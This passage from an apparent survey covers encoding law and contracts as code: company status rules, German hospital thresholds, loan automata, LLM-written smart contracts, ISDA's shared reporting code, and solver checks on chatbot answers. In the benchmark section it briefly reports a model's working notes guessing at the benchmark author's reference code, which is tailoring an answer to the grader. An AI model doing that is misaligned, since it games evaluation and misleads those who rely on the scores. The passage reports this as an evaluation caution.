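The records also bear on a disputed sentence, which provides that companies protected by the transitional provision do not count as small or medium under the grace period. This could mean that they can't have a grace period while the protection lasts, but get three years of it from April 2018. Bae's encoding adopts the stricter reading, that they never get one and lose their status in April 2018 if they are still too big. The two readings give different answers for 189 disclosures by 78 companies, and the companies' statements fit the stricter reading in 130 of those disclosures.

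No court or ministry has decided the question, and the companies' statements can't settle it because they are self-assessments. Bae argues that they still count as evidence, because a company that gives up a valuable status has probably thought about it, whereas many that kept it had repeated the previous year's wording. That is plausible, but the evidence is fragile, since the split was close until Bae corrected errors in how software had extracted the statements. A hand check then confirmed every statement that was clear enough to judge, and without the 19 unclear ones the split was 111 to 59. A practising lawyer who reviewed the encoding also preferred the stricter reading. The disputed sentence in the law contains no open-textured term, so even a rule about dates can leave a company's status for three years in doubt.

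Bae also used the disclosures to choose when the ordinary grace period begins, which raised the overall match from 87.3 to 89.1 per cent. To check that choice, Bae repeated it using half of the companies and tested the result on the other half, where the match was 89.2 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for the alternative. This check guards against fitting the rule to particular companies, but it would not catch a mistake that companies share.

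### Grading an encoding against its own author

Bae then had language models write encodings of the same law, and scored them both against the hand-written encoding and against the disclosures. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model, received different selections of the law:

| Law given to the model | Match with Bae's encoding | Match with disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the provisions required | 98.9% | 89.0% |
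| Provisions found by Bae's search system | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main articles | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The best encodings in the middle column almost perfectly reproduced one person's reading of the law. Bae, who is not a lawyer, wrote both the encoding and the list of provisions it required. A developer who saw only that column would conclude that the best encodings were almost perfect.

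The middle column also exaggerates the benefit of supplying the right provisions. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the author's encoding matches the records, and *d* the share in which a model's encoding departs from the author's. Each case has only two possible answers, so a departure turns a match into a mismatch where the author was right, and a mismatch into a match where the author was wrong. If departures are equally likely in both kinds of case, the model's match with the records is

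*p* − *d*(2*p* − 1).

With *p* at 0.891, a one-point difference in how often two models agree with Bae should shrink to about 0.78 percentage points when they are compared with the records instead. The actual differences shrank more. The search system's lead over the fixed list fell from 2.1 points to 0.6, and its lead over using no law at all fell from 5.0 to 2.4. The extra provisions had helped the model match Bae's reading disproportionately in cases where the disclosures contradicted that reading. Those cases were also harder, but the pattern remained when Bae compared cases of similar difficulty.

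Bae presents this as exploratory. The comparison planned in advance found no selection of law that was better across all four models tested, and one of the four did not show the shrinkage. The warning about grading holds regardless. It applies to any benchmark whose answers come from people who read the same text, including benchmarks that score a model's code by how closely it resembles an expert's. A capable model may even tailor its answer to the grader. In one response, Gemini's working notes mentioned "the benchmark author's reference code" and included a guess at it.

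An encoding can also match the records for the wrong reason. Given only current law, without the transitional provision, the model applied the ordinary grace period to companies that had qualified before 2015. This gave the right status until 2017, after which the two provisions lead to different results under Bae's reading. Independent records also contain errors. A second test, on US income tax, took its answers from TAXSIM, an established research calculator. For 52 of 2,000 invented returns, the models' encodings followed the statute's $2,500 steps while TAXSIM used a smooth approximation, so the encodings lost marks even though they were closer to the law.

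### A threshold and a doubt in German hospitals

LexTemporis also includes a case in which a standard regularly overrides a number. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they expect to perform a minimum number each year, so that surgeons keep in practice. In 2024, the minimum for breast cancer surgery was 50. A hospital submits a forecast, which entitles it to operate unless the health insurers refute the forecast because of "justified substantial doubts". Bae compared 7,845 decisions for 2021 to 2024 with a simple encoding that allowed a hospital to operate if its past numbers reached the minimum or a listed exception applied.

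The encoding agreed with 86.4 per cent of the decisions. A program that said yes to every hospital would have agreed with 91.7 per cent, because refusals were rare, though it would have missed all 648 of them, while the encoding caught 86 per cent. Most of the encoding's trouble came from hospitals that were below the minimum and had no exception:

| Year | Hospital decisions below the minimum | Share still allowed to operate |
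| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 201 | 34% |
| 2022 | 314 | 64% |
| 2023 | 436 | 71% |
| 2024 | 589 | 68% |

The phrase "justified substantial doubts" stayed the same throughout, but the guidance around it changed. For 2022, hospitals could cite the pandemic to explain low numbers. For 2023, insurers with such doubts were required, not just allowed, to refute a forecast. For 2024, the rules listed missing the minimum as a standard example of grounds for doubt, yet about 400 of the 589 hospitals below the minimum were still allowed to operate. Bae doesn't claim that any of these changes caused the shift, because the data cover only four years, with a pandemic in the middle.

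A more detailed encoding could include the presumption in the hospital's favour, the listed exceptions and the steps insurers must follow. It could also flag for review every hospital below the minimum. But the insurers would still have to decide whether a hospital that performed 45 operations last year has good grounds to expect 50.

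## Financial contracts and trade reports written as code

Unlike the German insurers, who had to apply words that somebody else had chosen, the parties to a contract choose their own, so they can use terms that a computer can check and name someone to decide the rest. A contract is computable if a computer can execute or reason about at least some of its terms. Banks can also use such code to report their derivatives trades, as many countries require, and their trade association now maintains shared programs that produce the reports.

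### A loan as a table of states and events

*Contract as Automaton* (Flood and Goodenough, 2015) encodes a short loan agreement between a bank and a company. The bank lends $1,000 in June 2014. The company repays $550 on 1 June 2015 and $525 on 1 June 2016, which covers the principal and 5 per cent interest. It also promises to pay its taxes on time and guarantees that its assets exceed its liabilities. If it misses a payment, breaks one of these promises or files for bankruptcy, the bank can give notice, and the company then has two days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the whole debt falls due at once.

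The encoding is a finite-state automaton, like those that track simple grammars during constrained decoding. It is deterministic, which means that each event has exactly one result in each state. Formally, it consists of:

- *Q*, a finite set of states, such as "payment 1 due"
- Σ, a finite set of events, such as "company pays $550"
- δ: *Q* × Σ → *Q*, a function that gives the next state for every state and event
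- *q*₀, the state in which the contract starts
- *F*, the states in which it can end, which here are fulfilled, cancelled and in litigation

The loan needs 27 states and 20 events. If all goes well, seven events take it from start to finish:

| Event | New state |
| --- | --- |
| Both parties sign | contract active |
| Company requests the money | principal requested |
| Bank advances $1,000 | payment 1 accruing |
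| 1 June 2015 | payment 1 due |
| Company pays $550 | payment 2 accruing |
| 1 June 2016 | payment 2 due |
| Company pays $525 | fulfilled |

Because the automaton stores only its current state, a company that pays a tax bill late but cures the default in time returns to "payment 1 accruing", the same state as a company that was never in default. Most of a contract's complexity comes from such departures from the normal course of events. Flood and Goodenough also wrote all the acceptable sequences of events as a single pattern of 109 symbols, 82 of which deal with defaults.

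### Gaps in the table

The function δ is a table with a cell for each combination of state and event, so a program can search it for conflicts and gaps. A conflict is a cell to which two clauses assign different results, and a gap is a cell left empty because nobody considered that case. But most events should leave a contract unchanged most of the time, so Flood and Goodenough let every unspecified cell mean "no change". This default fills 444 of the 540 cells, and the table doesn't show whether a "no change" was deliberate or an oversight.

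At least some are oversights. Suppose the company files for bankruptcy on 1 June 2015, when the first payment is due. Under the agreement, a filing is a ground for default whenever it happens, but in the table, bankruptcy has no effect in the state "payment 1 due". If the company then pays its $550, the loan moves to "payment 2 accruing" with no record of the bankruptcy.

The two-day period for curing a default causes another problem. Suppose the bank gives notice of an unpaid tax bill on 31 May 2015, and the company pays the tax and tells the bank late on 1 June. The loan returns to "payment 1 accruing", where the first payment falls due when 1 June arrives. But that date has already arrived, so the payment never falls due, and if the company pays it anyway, the state doesn't change. There is also a simpler mistake, which a program could find instantly: one of the 20 events, "payment default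 cured", has no effect in any state.

The agreement covers these cases, so the errors are in the encoding. The table also shows a gap in the agreement itself. If the bank never advances the $1,000, the loan enters a state for the bank's default. The company can leave that state only by suing, by agreeing on a change with the bank, or by waiting until its claim expires. The agreement provides for notice, a chance to cure and a fixed sum when the company defaults, but not when the bank does.

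In *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, Watt, Goodenough and Wong encoded a version of the same loan in L4, a language for legal rules. Each L4 rule specifies a party, what that party must, may or must not do, a deadline, and what follows if the party complies or fails. Several duties can apply at once, so the company's guarantee of its solvency stays in force on the day a payment is due, whereas the automaton drops the guarantee in its payment-due state.

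Parallel duties created a new problem. When a default makes the whole loan repayable, the earlier duties should end, but in the L4 version they continue. The software also keeps running when one rule requires an action that another forbids. Watt and colleagues left both problems for later work.

### When someone has to decide

The automaton takes a yes or no answer to whether the company's assets exceed its liabilities. An accountant has to supply that answer and may need to make many assumptions to reach it. Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that their method moves much of a contract's ambiguity from the transitions to the definitions of the events.

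Commercial loans often contain a vaguer condition that lets the bank withhold money or demand repayment after a "material adverse change" in the borrower's business. No table can determine whether losing a large customer is such a change. A programmer can add an event called "material adverse change confirmed" and link it to the notice of default, but the contract has to say who confirms it. If the bank does, the borrower will want a way to challenge the decision. If an independent accountant does, the contract needs a deadline for the decision and a rule for what happens if the accountant misses it.

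The parties could replace the phrase with a number, such as a 30 per cent fall in annual revenue, which a program could read from the audited accounts. The clause would then be predictable, but it would miss a company that has just lost its operating licence and whose revenue has not yet fallen.

*From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) describes a legal calculus called Stipula. A legal calculus is a small programming language with a precise meaning for each legal element, such as a permission, an obligation or a transfer of money. A Stipula contract can include the person who decides as a party, called the "Authority", alongside the other parties.

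In one example, a bicycle rental costs €10 and the borrower pays €20, half of it as security. The program holds the money and gives the borrower a code for the lock. If the borrower returns the bicycle and the lender confirms that it is undamaged, each gets €10. If either raises a dispute, only the Authority can act. It gives its reasons and a number between 0 and 1, and the program pays that share of the €20 to the lender and the rest to the borrower. If the number is 0.75, the lender gets €15 and the borrower €5.

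The program guarantees that the two payments add up to €20 and that only the Authority can release the money during the dispute, but it cannot guarantee that the Authority looked at the bicycle. The published code also sets no deadline for the verdict, so the €20 would stay locked if the Authority never decided. The code is simpler than the rental agreement, which describes half the payment as cover for late return, loss or damage. As Crafa acknowledges, the program does not charge for late return.

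When a contract depends on an outside fact rather than a judgment, Stipula uses a named party called a "data provider". In a bet on a football match, the data provider must fetch the result from a source the bettors agreed on, and the program returns both stakes if no result arrives in time. Crafa prefers a named party to an automatic web service because a web service is hard to hold legally responsible for a wrong result.

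Cryptography can prove that a settlement was calculated correctly, but not that the data behind it was accurate. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) presents a protocol that divides a locked sum between two parties according to how fully they kept a confidential agreement. A mathematical proof lets others verify the settlement without seeing the terms, but an independent evaluator still supplies the data. If the evaluator reports damage to a flat that the tenant left in perfect condition, the protocol will divide the deposit wrongly and the proof will still be valid.

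### How a court reads a coded contract

Some early supporters of smart contracts, programs that move money automatically on a blockchain, held that the code should prevail in any dispute. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to drain much of its money. On that view the attacker had only used the contract's terms, but most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the blockchain that undid the transfer. Crafa concludes that with so much money at stake, nobody is willing to treat a security error as part of the contract they signed.

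The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate smart legal contracts without new legislation. It said a court should interpret a term written in code by asking what the term would have meant to a reasonable person who understands code. This adapts the ordinary test for contracts, which asks what the words would have meant to a reasonable reader with the parties' background knowledge. The program's actual output doesn't settle the question, because a bug can make the program do something no reasonable coder would have expected.

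The Commission also advised parties who use both text and code to state which one prevails. In the loan above, if the text prevailed, the bank could still rely on the bankruptcy filing that the automaton missed. If the code prevailed, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable coder would read "no change" as a deliberate choice or an obvious mistake. Legal rules outside the contract also apply, whatever the code provides. Crafa's examples are a legal limit on interest rates and a consumer's right to withdraw from an online purchase.

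### Contracts encoded by language models

Insurance policies suit this kind of encoding because cover usually depends on a list of conditions and exclusions. In 2024, in work connected with Stanford's CodeX centre for legal informatics, Manuj Kant and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models could translate a simple health insurance contract into a logic program. GPT-4o failed, but o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded. A working logic program can identify which condition a rejected claim failed to meet. The test covered only one contract, however, and insurers' policies are usually much longer.

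In a larger study a year later, *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave five legal contracts to four models from 2024, which produced 20 smart contracts. All 20 were syntactically valid, although the researchers allowed up to three attempts and kept the best.

The researchers modelled the legal contracts and the programs as Petri nets to test whether the programs did what the contracts required. These are diagrams of conditions and actions from which software can list every possible sequence of events, or "behaviour". Two lawyers checked the models of the legal contracts. The functional equivalence score is the share of a legal contract's behaviours for which the program reaches the same legal result, even if it takes different steps.

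| Legal contract | Behaviours | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza delivery | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sale of meat | 12 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Digital currency terms | 12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy trading | 24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the digital currency partly reflect the scoring. Every behaviour in that contract ends with the company pausing the service. Three of the models left out the pause, and that omission alone meant that none of their behaviours could end correctly. Llama's program had a more dangerous fault, which let ordinary users take actions that the contract reserved for authorised addresses.

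The exact values may also be unreliable. With 12 behaviours, a share can't be 0.24 or 0.29, because three behaviours would give 0.25 and four would give 0.33. A second measure, precision, is the share of the program's behaviours that belong in the legal contract. By definition it has the same numerator as the functional equivalence score, but Gemini's program for the digital currency scored 1 on precision and 0 on equivalence, so the researchers must have counted matches differently for the two measures. The broad pattern of scores falling as contracts become more complex does not depend on these details.

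Current models would probably score much higher. A bank that used one would still need to compare the generated code with the legal contract, because all 20 programs would have passed a check that only tested whether they compiled.

### One reading of the reporting rules for a whole industry

Trade reports have to satisfy a regulator, whereas a contract's code has to satisfy only the contract's parties, and thousands of firms have to produce the reports from the same rules. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring firms to report derivatives trades to central databases called trade repositories.

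Firms traditionally write their own reporting software, so they may interpret the same rule differently (ISDA, 2023). The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, offers a shared alternative called Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR). An industry committee agrees on an interpretation of a set of rules, and programmers turn it into open-access code. More than 20 institutions contribute, according to a study by ISDA and the consultancy Capgemini (ISDA, 2025).

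The code needs every firm's trades in the same form, which the Common Domain Model (CDM) provides. The CDM is an open-source standard for describing financial products, trades, and the events in a trade's life, such as an early termination. A firm converts its own records into the CDM, and the DRR code computes the report's fields from the converted records. For most jurisdictions, the output is a message in ISO 20022, an international format for financial data, which the firm can send directly to a repository.

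A firm does not have to rely on the code for its reports. ISDA (2022) suggested that firms could also use the first version, which covered the rules of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to compare their own reading of them with the industry's.

### Following one field from the rule to the report

One common field is the notional amount, which indicates the size of a trade. For an option on shares, international guidance that many regulators follow defines it as the strike price multiplied by the number of shares. The strike price is the price at which the holder may buy or sell. Suppose a bank sells 100 options, each covering 100 shares, at a strike price of $50:

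| Stage | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | strike price × number of shares |
| Bank's own record | 100 options, 100 shares each, strike $50 |
| Trade in the CDM | 10,000 shares, strike $50 |
| Shared code | 10,000 × $50 |
| Field in the report | 500,000, in US dollars |

Without shared code, another bank might use the current share price instead. At $48 a share, it would report the same trade as $480,000. Once the committee has settled on using the strike price and both banks use its code, they report the same amount.

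The banks still have to convert their own records. If a programmer overlooks that each option covers 100 shares, the trade enters the CDM as 100 shares and the report gives its size as $5,000. The code has applied the correct rule and the field is in the right format, but the regulator receives one hundredth of the true figure. According to ISDA's study, firms can convert their records in the systems that first record trades, in a central data store, or just before reporting. Converting just before reporting is the quickest to set up, but it leaves the firm's older data models in place.

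Srinivasan (2026), in *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*, reports that the tool ISDA released in October 2026 links coding decisions to the regulations and to the industry's discussions. ISDA had earlier said that the tool would use AI to extract information from the minutes of its working groups. A compliance officer who doubted the $500,000 could look up why the committee chose the strike price and more easily challenge that interpretation, if the minutes recorded the reason and the AI found it.

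### From British pilots to a global code base

British regulators had tried a more ambitious version. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England began a project with Barclays, HSBC, Santander and four other firms, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 2 Viability Assessment*. One motive was the cost of reporting, which the head of the FCA put at between £1.5 billion and £4 billion a year for 58,000 firms, according to A-Team Insight's *UK FCA Targets up to £4 billion of Reporting Costs*.

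The first phase, from June to December 2018, explored writing regulation in a form a machine could execute, according to the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting*. The second, from February to October 2019, tested specialised programming languages for this purpose and modelled costs and benefits. ISDA supplied a version of the CDM for the derivatives work, according to WatersTechnology's *ISDA Deploys Reporting Blueprint for Derivatives Markets*.

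The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting pilot phase 2* describes the engagement as a completed proof of concept, and the regulators did not go on to replace their rulebooks with code. Their later programme, set out in the Bank's *Transforming Data Collection*, aims for common data standards, modernised reporting instructions and more integrated reporting.

ISDA's code, by contrast, has kept expanding. By late 2025 it covered eight sets of rules, in the United States, Japan, the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong. ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023), since updated, lists 14 planned sets in nine jurisdictions. The additions include Switzerland and further EU and British rules.

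DRR's coverage has grown faster than its use. In November 2025 four institutions were using it: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation and Banque Pictet. Another 15 were running trials. The French bank Natixis CIB had adopted it by April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026). ISDA (2026) announced that the London Stock Exchange Group had built DRR into TradeAgent, a platform that processes trades after they are agreed. This could bring the code to firms that would not install it themselves.

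The code's niche programming language may be one obstacle to adoption. In *JP Morgan retools Isda’s CDM for an AI world*, Jheeta (2026) reported in October that new contributions from JP Morgan could help raise adoption.

### What an acceptance rate measures

The published evidence on performance comes from ISDA and firms that chose to adopt its code. In interviews for the 2025 study, the firms reported that repositories accepted 100 per cent of their submissions under Singapore's rules and 98.2 per cent under the EU's, and that running costs had fallen by up to 50 per cent. Full implementation took 12 to 21 months on average, and adding another jurisdiction typically took less than three months.

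An acceptance rate measures how often reports pass the repository's checks, which cover the format of a message and the consistency of its fields. A report that gives a notional amount of $5,000 for a $500,000 trade could pass. Measuring legal correctness would require comparing a sample of reports with the original trades and the regulations. No independent study appears to have done this for DRR, or to have audited the savings. The figure of "up to 50 per cent" is the best result that any interviewee reported, so it gives little idea of the average.

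In the EU, both parties to a derivatives trade normally have to report it, and repositories compare the two versions, which partially checks their accuracy. ISDA claims that DRR reduces mismatches, which seems likely. But banks that use the same code also share its mistakes, so a match becomes weaker evidence that the reports are correct as more firms adopt the code.

Even so, trade reporting suits this approach unusually well. Most fields hold numbers, dates or codes from a fixed list, and firms already store the underlying facts electronically. Each rule also applies to a huge number of trades, which spreads the cost of encoding it. An industry committee can settle small questions of interpretation before anyone sends a report. A benefits agency lacks these advantages when it must decide whether a claimant's illness prevents her from working.

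The remaining difficulties come mostly from the rules. *Derivatives industry blasts EU reporting framework* (Clancy, 2025) reports complaints made at an event held by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, about duplicate and ambiguous requirements. A committee can choose one interpretation of an ambiguous requirement, but the regulator may prefer another.

Rules also change. Wilkes (2026), in *Report once*, describes a plan to merge three EU reporting regimes, which critics expect to bring little return. If the plan goes ahead, shared code would at least let the industry make much of the change once instead of in every firm. For some trades, firms must first work out whether they have to report them at all. According to its *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)*, ISDA asked for proposals for a separate "trade eligibility" solution in late 2026.

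### Who is liable when the shared code is wrong

The duty to report falls on the firm, even when it follows an industry interpretation. ISDA promises only that DRR will substantially reduce the risk of penalties. In its 2025 study, ISDA expects a firm's lawyers to approve the interpretations and its compliance staff to look for any that conflict with the firm's own view. A regulator may treat a firm more leniently for following a documented industry interpretation, but generally doesn't have to. A firm fined because of an error in free, open-access code may find it hard to recover the money from anyone.

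Shared code can also spread one mistake to many firms. If the committee misreads the definition of notional amount, every firm that uses the code misreports it in the same way at the same time, whereas a single bank's misreading affects only its own reports. One correction to the shared code can fix all the firms' future reports, though each firm may still have to resubmit its old ones.

Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by approving the code. After the British pilots, the Bank of England and the FCA planned a joint review of the legal implications of writing reporting instructions as code. In Canada, the Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing ISDA's code for its current technical manual and working with ISDA to encode the next version. They aim to finish before user testing, which they expect to begin in mid-April 2027. A firm that followed code its regulator had helped to write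 could defend itself much better if accused of misreporting.

Strate, South Africa's only licensed trade repository for derivatives, will publish the reporting rules as DRR code before reporting begins, which ISDA describes as a first. But Strate is not the regulator, so it is unclear whether the regulator would have to accept the code if it conflicted with the written rules.

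## Checking answers against a formal policy before release

Trade reports consist mostly of numbers and codes, but an airline's or shop's chatbot has to answer customers in ordinary sentences. Masking the model's tokens can control the form of these sentences but rarely their meaning. A company can instead let the model write freely, translate the finished answer into logic, and release it only if a solver finds that it follows from an encoding of the company's policy.

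Amazon offers this method as Automated Reasoning checks, part of a set of safeguards for companies that build on language models. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2026). As in Ma and colleagues' system for car software, the model repairs a draft that fails. But a chatbot's answer is prose, so software has to translate it before a solver can test it.

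### Encoding a refund policy

Suppose a shop's policy says that customers may have a refund within 30 days of purchase unless the item was a final sale. To encode a policy, the service splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each one into rules and variables, with a description of each variable in words. Software then merges variables from different passages that mean the same thing. The shop's policy needs three variables:

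- *d*, the number of days since the purchase
- *f*, true if the item was a final sale
- *r*, true if the customer may have a refund

It also needs one rule:

*r* if and only if (*d* ≤ 30 and not *f*)

The words "only if" are an interpretation, because the policy doesn't expressly say that nobody else can get a refund. If the model encoded only "if *d* ≤ 30 and not *f*, then *r*", the solver could never confirm an answer saying that a customer can't get a refund.

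An employee can review and correct the encoding before the chatbot uses it, but this step is optional. The service displays the rules in structured English, warns about contradictions and unused variables, and generates test cases for the employee to mark right or wrong.

### From draft answer to verdict

A customer writes, "I bought a coat 12 days ago. Can I have a refund?" and the chatbot drafts "Yes, you can." A language model translates the exchange into a premise, *d* = 12, and a conclusion, *r*. The solver then checks whether any case that fits the policy and the premise makes the conclusion false, and whether any such case makes it true.

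Here it finds both. If the coat was a final sale, *r* is false, and otherwise *r* is true. The draft may be right, but it doesn't follow from what the customer said, so its verdict is "Satisfiable". Other drafts give other results:

| Draft answer | Premises | Conclusion | Could it be false? | Could it be true? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought 12 days ago, so you can have a refund | *d* = 12 | *r* | yes | yes | Satisfiable |
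| Bought 12 days ago and not a final sale, so you can | *d* = 12, not *f* | *r* | no | yes | Valid |
| Bought 45 days ago, so you can | *d* = 45 | *r* | yes | no | Invalid |

Before these tests, the solver checks whether the premises contradict the policy. If they do, it returns "Impossible". This check comes first because every conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the solver would otherwise confirm any answer.

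An "Impossible" verdict can also reveal a mistake in the encoding. An and colleagues encoded an airline's policy that first ruled out refunds for anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later allowed them in special circumstances, such as when the airline had denied a passenger boarding. The encoding contained both rules but did not treat the second as an exception to the first, so a correct answer about a passenger denied boarding came back as "Impossible", with the two conflicting rules attached.

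The remaining verdicts concern the translation. The text may be too long, it may not fit the policy's variables, or the translations may disagree.

### Three translations of one answer

The solver's logic is exact, but the language model that translates the answer can make mistakes. The service therefore has three models translate the answer separately, and the solver compares the meaning of the results. For example, "at most 30 days" and "fewer than 31 days" count as the same when days are whole numbers. Each translated claim's confidence score is the share of the translations that imply it. By default, all three must imply it.

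Suppose the shop's encoding also has a variable for the days since delivery, and the customer writes "I got the coat 12 days ago." Two models translate this as 12 days since purchase and the third as 12 days since delivery. The first reading scores only two thirds, so the verdict is "TranslationAmbiguous". The service returns both translations with a case that fits only one of them, such as a coat bought 40 days ago and delivered 12 days ago, and the chatbot can ask for the date of purchase. If all three models had read "got" as "bought", the check would have missed the mistake. The whole check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

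### Revising until the solver agrees

For the first draft about the coat, the service would return the two cases the solver found, one with a final sale and one without. The model can then add the missing condition: "Yes, as long as it wasn't a final sale." With that condition, the conclusion must be true, so the verdict becomes "Valid".

An and colleagues checked generated answers against the policies of six businesses. Three rounds of revision raised the share of answers graded "Valid" from 9 to 46 per cent. The same checker supplied the feedback and graded the results, so the rise doesn't prove that the answers became more accurate.

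A stricter test used 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents, so no answer deserved approval. The models revised their answers up to ten times. The service eventually approved 1 of the 14, a panel of three model judges approved 9, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved all 14. A lenient reviewer will eventually accept an answer if it is revised enough times, whether or not the answer is right.

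### What soundness above 99 per cent means

The main benchmark contained 563 answers, 377 correct and 186 incorrect, to questions about 59 documents. An and colleagues made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, so these errors may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. The service encoded the documents automatically, and nobody corrected the encodings. It checked every answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

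An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

The service wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent, so soundness means little without recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approves. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 per cent, and left the other 962 unconfirmed.

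Model judges took the same test. They read the document and the answer and gave a verdict directly, without any encoding:

| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
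| Three model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

The last column is more useful to a customer who has just received an approved answer. About 1 in 18 of the service's approvals were wrong, compared with about 1 in 14 for the judge with extended reasoning. Most of the service's advantage in soundness comes from approving far fewer answers. With a single translation, the service was no better than the panel of judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

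Compared with the judge that used extended reasoning, the service gave 39 fewer wrong approvals but also 453 fewer right ones, or about 12 for each mistake avoided. That trade-off may suit a bank whose chatbot could wrongly promise an interest-free loan. A clothes shop would probably find it cheaper to honour the occasional mistaken refund. An and colleagues point out that an unconfirmed answer can be revised or passed to an employee, but with a recall of 15 per cent, employees would have many answers to check.

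Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are faulty. A third of the answers in this test were faulty, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 67 per cent. If a chatbot were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the same checker would score 95 per cent. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, would probably be better judges and translators.

The benchmark's correct answers came from people who had read the documents, so the figure reflects errors in encoding and translation, but nobody checked whether the documents stated the law correctly. Consumers in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. If a customer there bought the coat online 12 days ago, the answer "It was a final sale, so you can't have a refund" would be "Valid" under the shop's policy but legally wrong.

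### What people found in an airline's policy

An and colleagues also had people correct the encoding of Ryanair's refund policy and tested it before and after. The work took several person-hours. The service approved 11 of 44 correct answers with the automatic encoding and 20 with the corrected one. It approved 2 of 18 faulty answers before the corrections and none after. Only about a third of the test cases were new to the people who made the corrections, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the encoding to the test. Eighteen faulty answers are also too few to show that the service rarely approves faulty answers. A checker that approved 15 per cent of them would have about a one in twenty chance of approving none in a sample of 18.

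Some of the problems were ambiguities in the policy itself, which only the airline can resolve. The policy offered a refund for a departure delayed by at least five hours, but didn't make clear whether a passenger who waited and then flew could claim one. It also left open what happened if a death occurred on the day of travel rather than before it.

A person can review a short refund policy by hand. An and colleagues encoded a 274-page document as 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Mistakes often arise from how rules interact, so reviewers of an encoding that large need software to help.

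### Translating a rule back into English

One way to find errors in encoded rules is to translate each rule back into English, encode that English again, and have a solver compare the two encodings. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, without needing anyone to write a correct encoding first.

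If the English version of the shop's rule lost the words "unless the item was a final sale", the second encoding would allow refunds on final sales and the first would not. The solver would report the difference with an example, such as a final-sale coat bought 12 days ago. A language model would then decide which of the three translations went wrong, and the software would redo that step and any that depended on it.

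| Law and model | Encodings agreed at first | After up to three repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transportation, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 150 | 128 |
| Transportation, GPT-5.2 | 92 of 150 | 124 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 of 77 | 66 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 51 of 76 | 60 |

GPT-5.2 did worse after repair because it identified the first translation as the faulty step nearly every time. This was mostly due to the order in which the prompt told it to check the steps. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 136 transportation rules and 72 wildlife rules agreed.

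Agreement doesn't guarantee that an encoding is right. If the first encoding of the refund rule omitted final sales, the English version and the second encoding would omit them too, and the solver would find the two encodings identical. Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient. They used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. The model marked about 16 per cent of the rules whose encodings agreed as unrelated or contradictory, against 29 per cent of the others. These rates are rough because the model makes mistakes on legal text, but they suggest that agreement is useful evidence, though far from proof.

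The rules that never agreed often contained exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depended on another fact. The method also processes each rule separately, so it would miss an exception in another section, like the one in Ryanair's policy.

Comparing the English versions by eye would be less reliable than using a solver. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had models explain 587 policies that control access to files in the cloud and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. For reasoning models, explanations of the original and rebuilt policies scored 91 to 96 per cent for similarity. But the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same access as the originals ranged from 36 to 94 per cent, depending on the model.

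### Showing people what an encoding allows

A person who knows the policy can catch errors that a round trip misses, if the encoding is readable. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that computes a pattern describing every file a cloud policy makes accessible. The exact pattern can be unreadable, with more than 4,000 characters in one example, so a language model proposes a shorter one. A program then counts the file names, up to a set length, that match both patterns. If the overlap is too small, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

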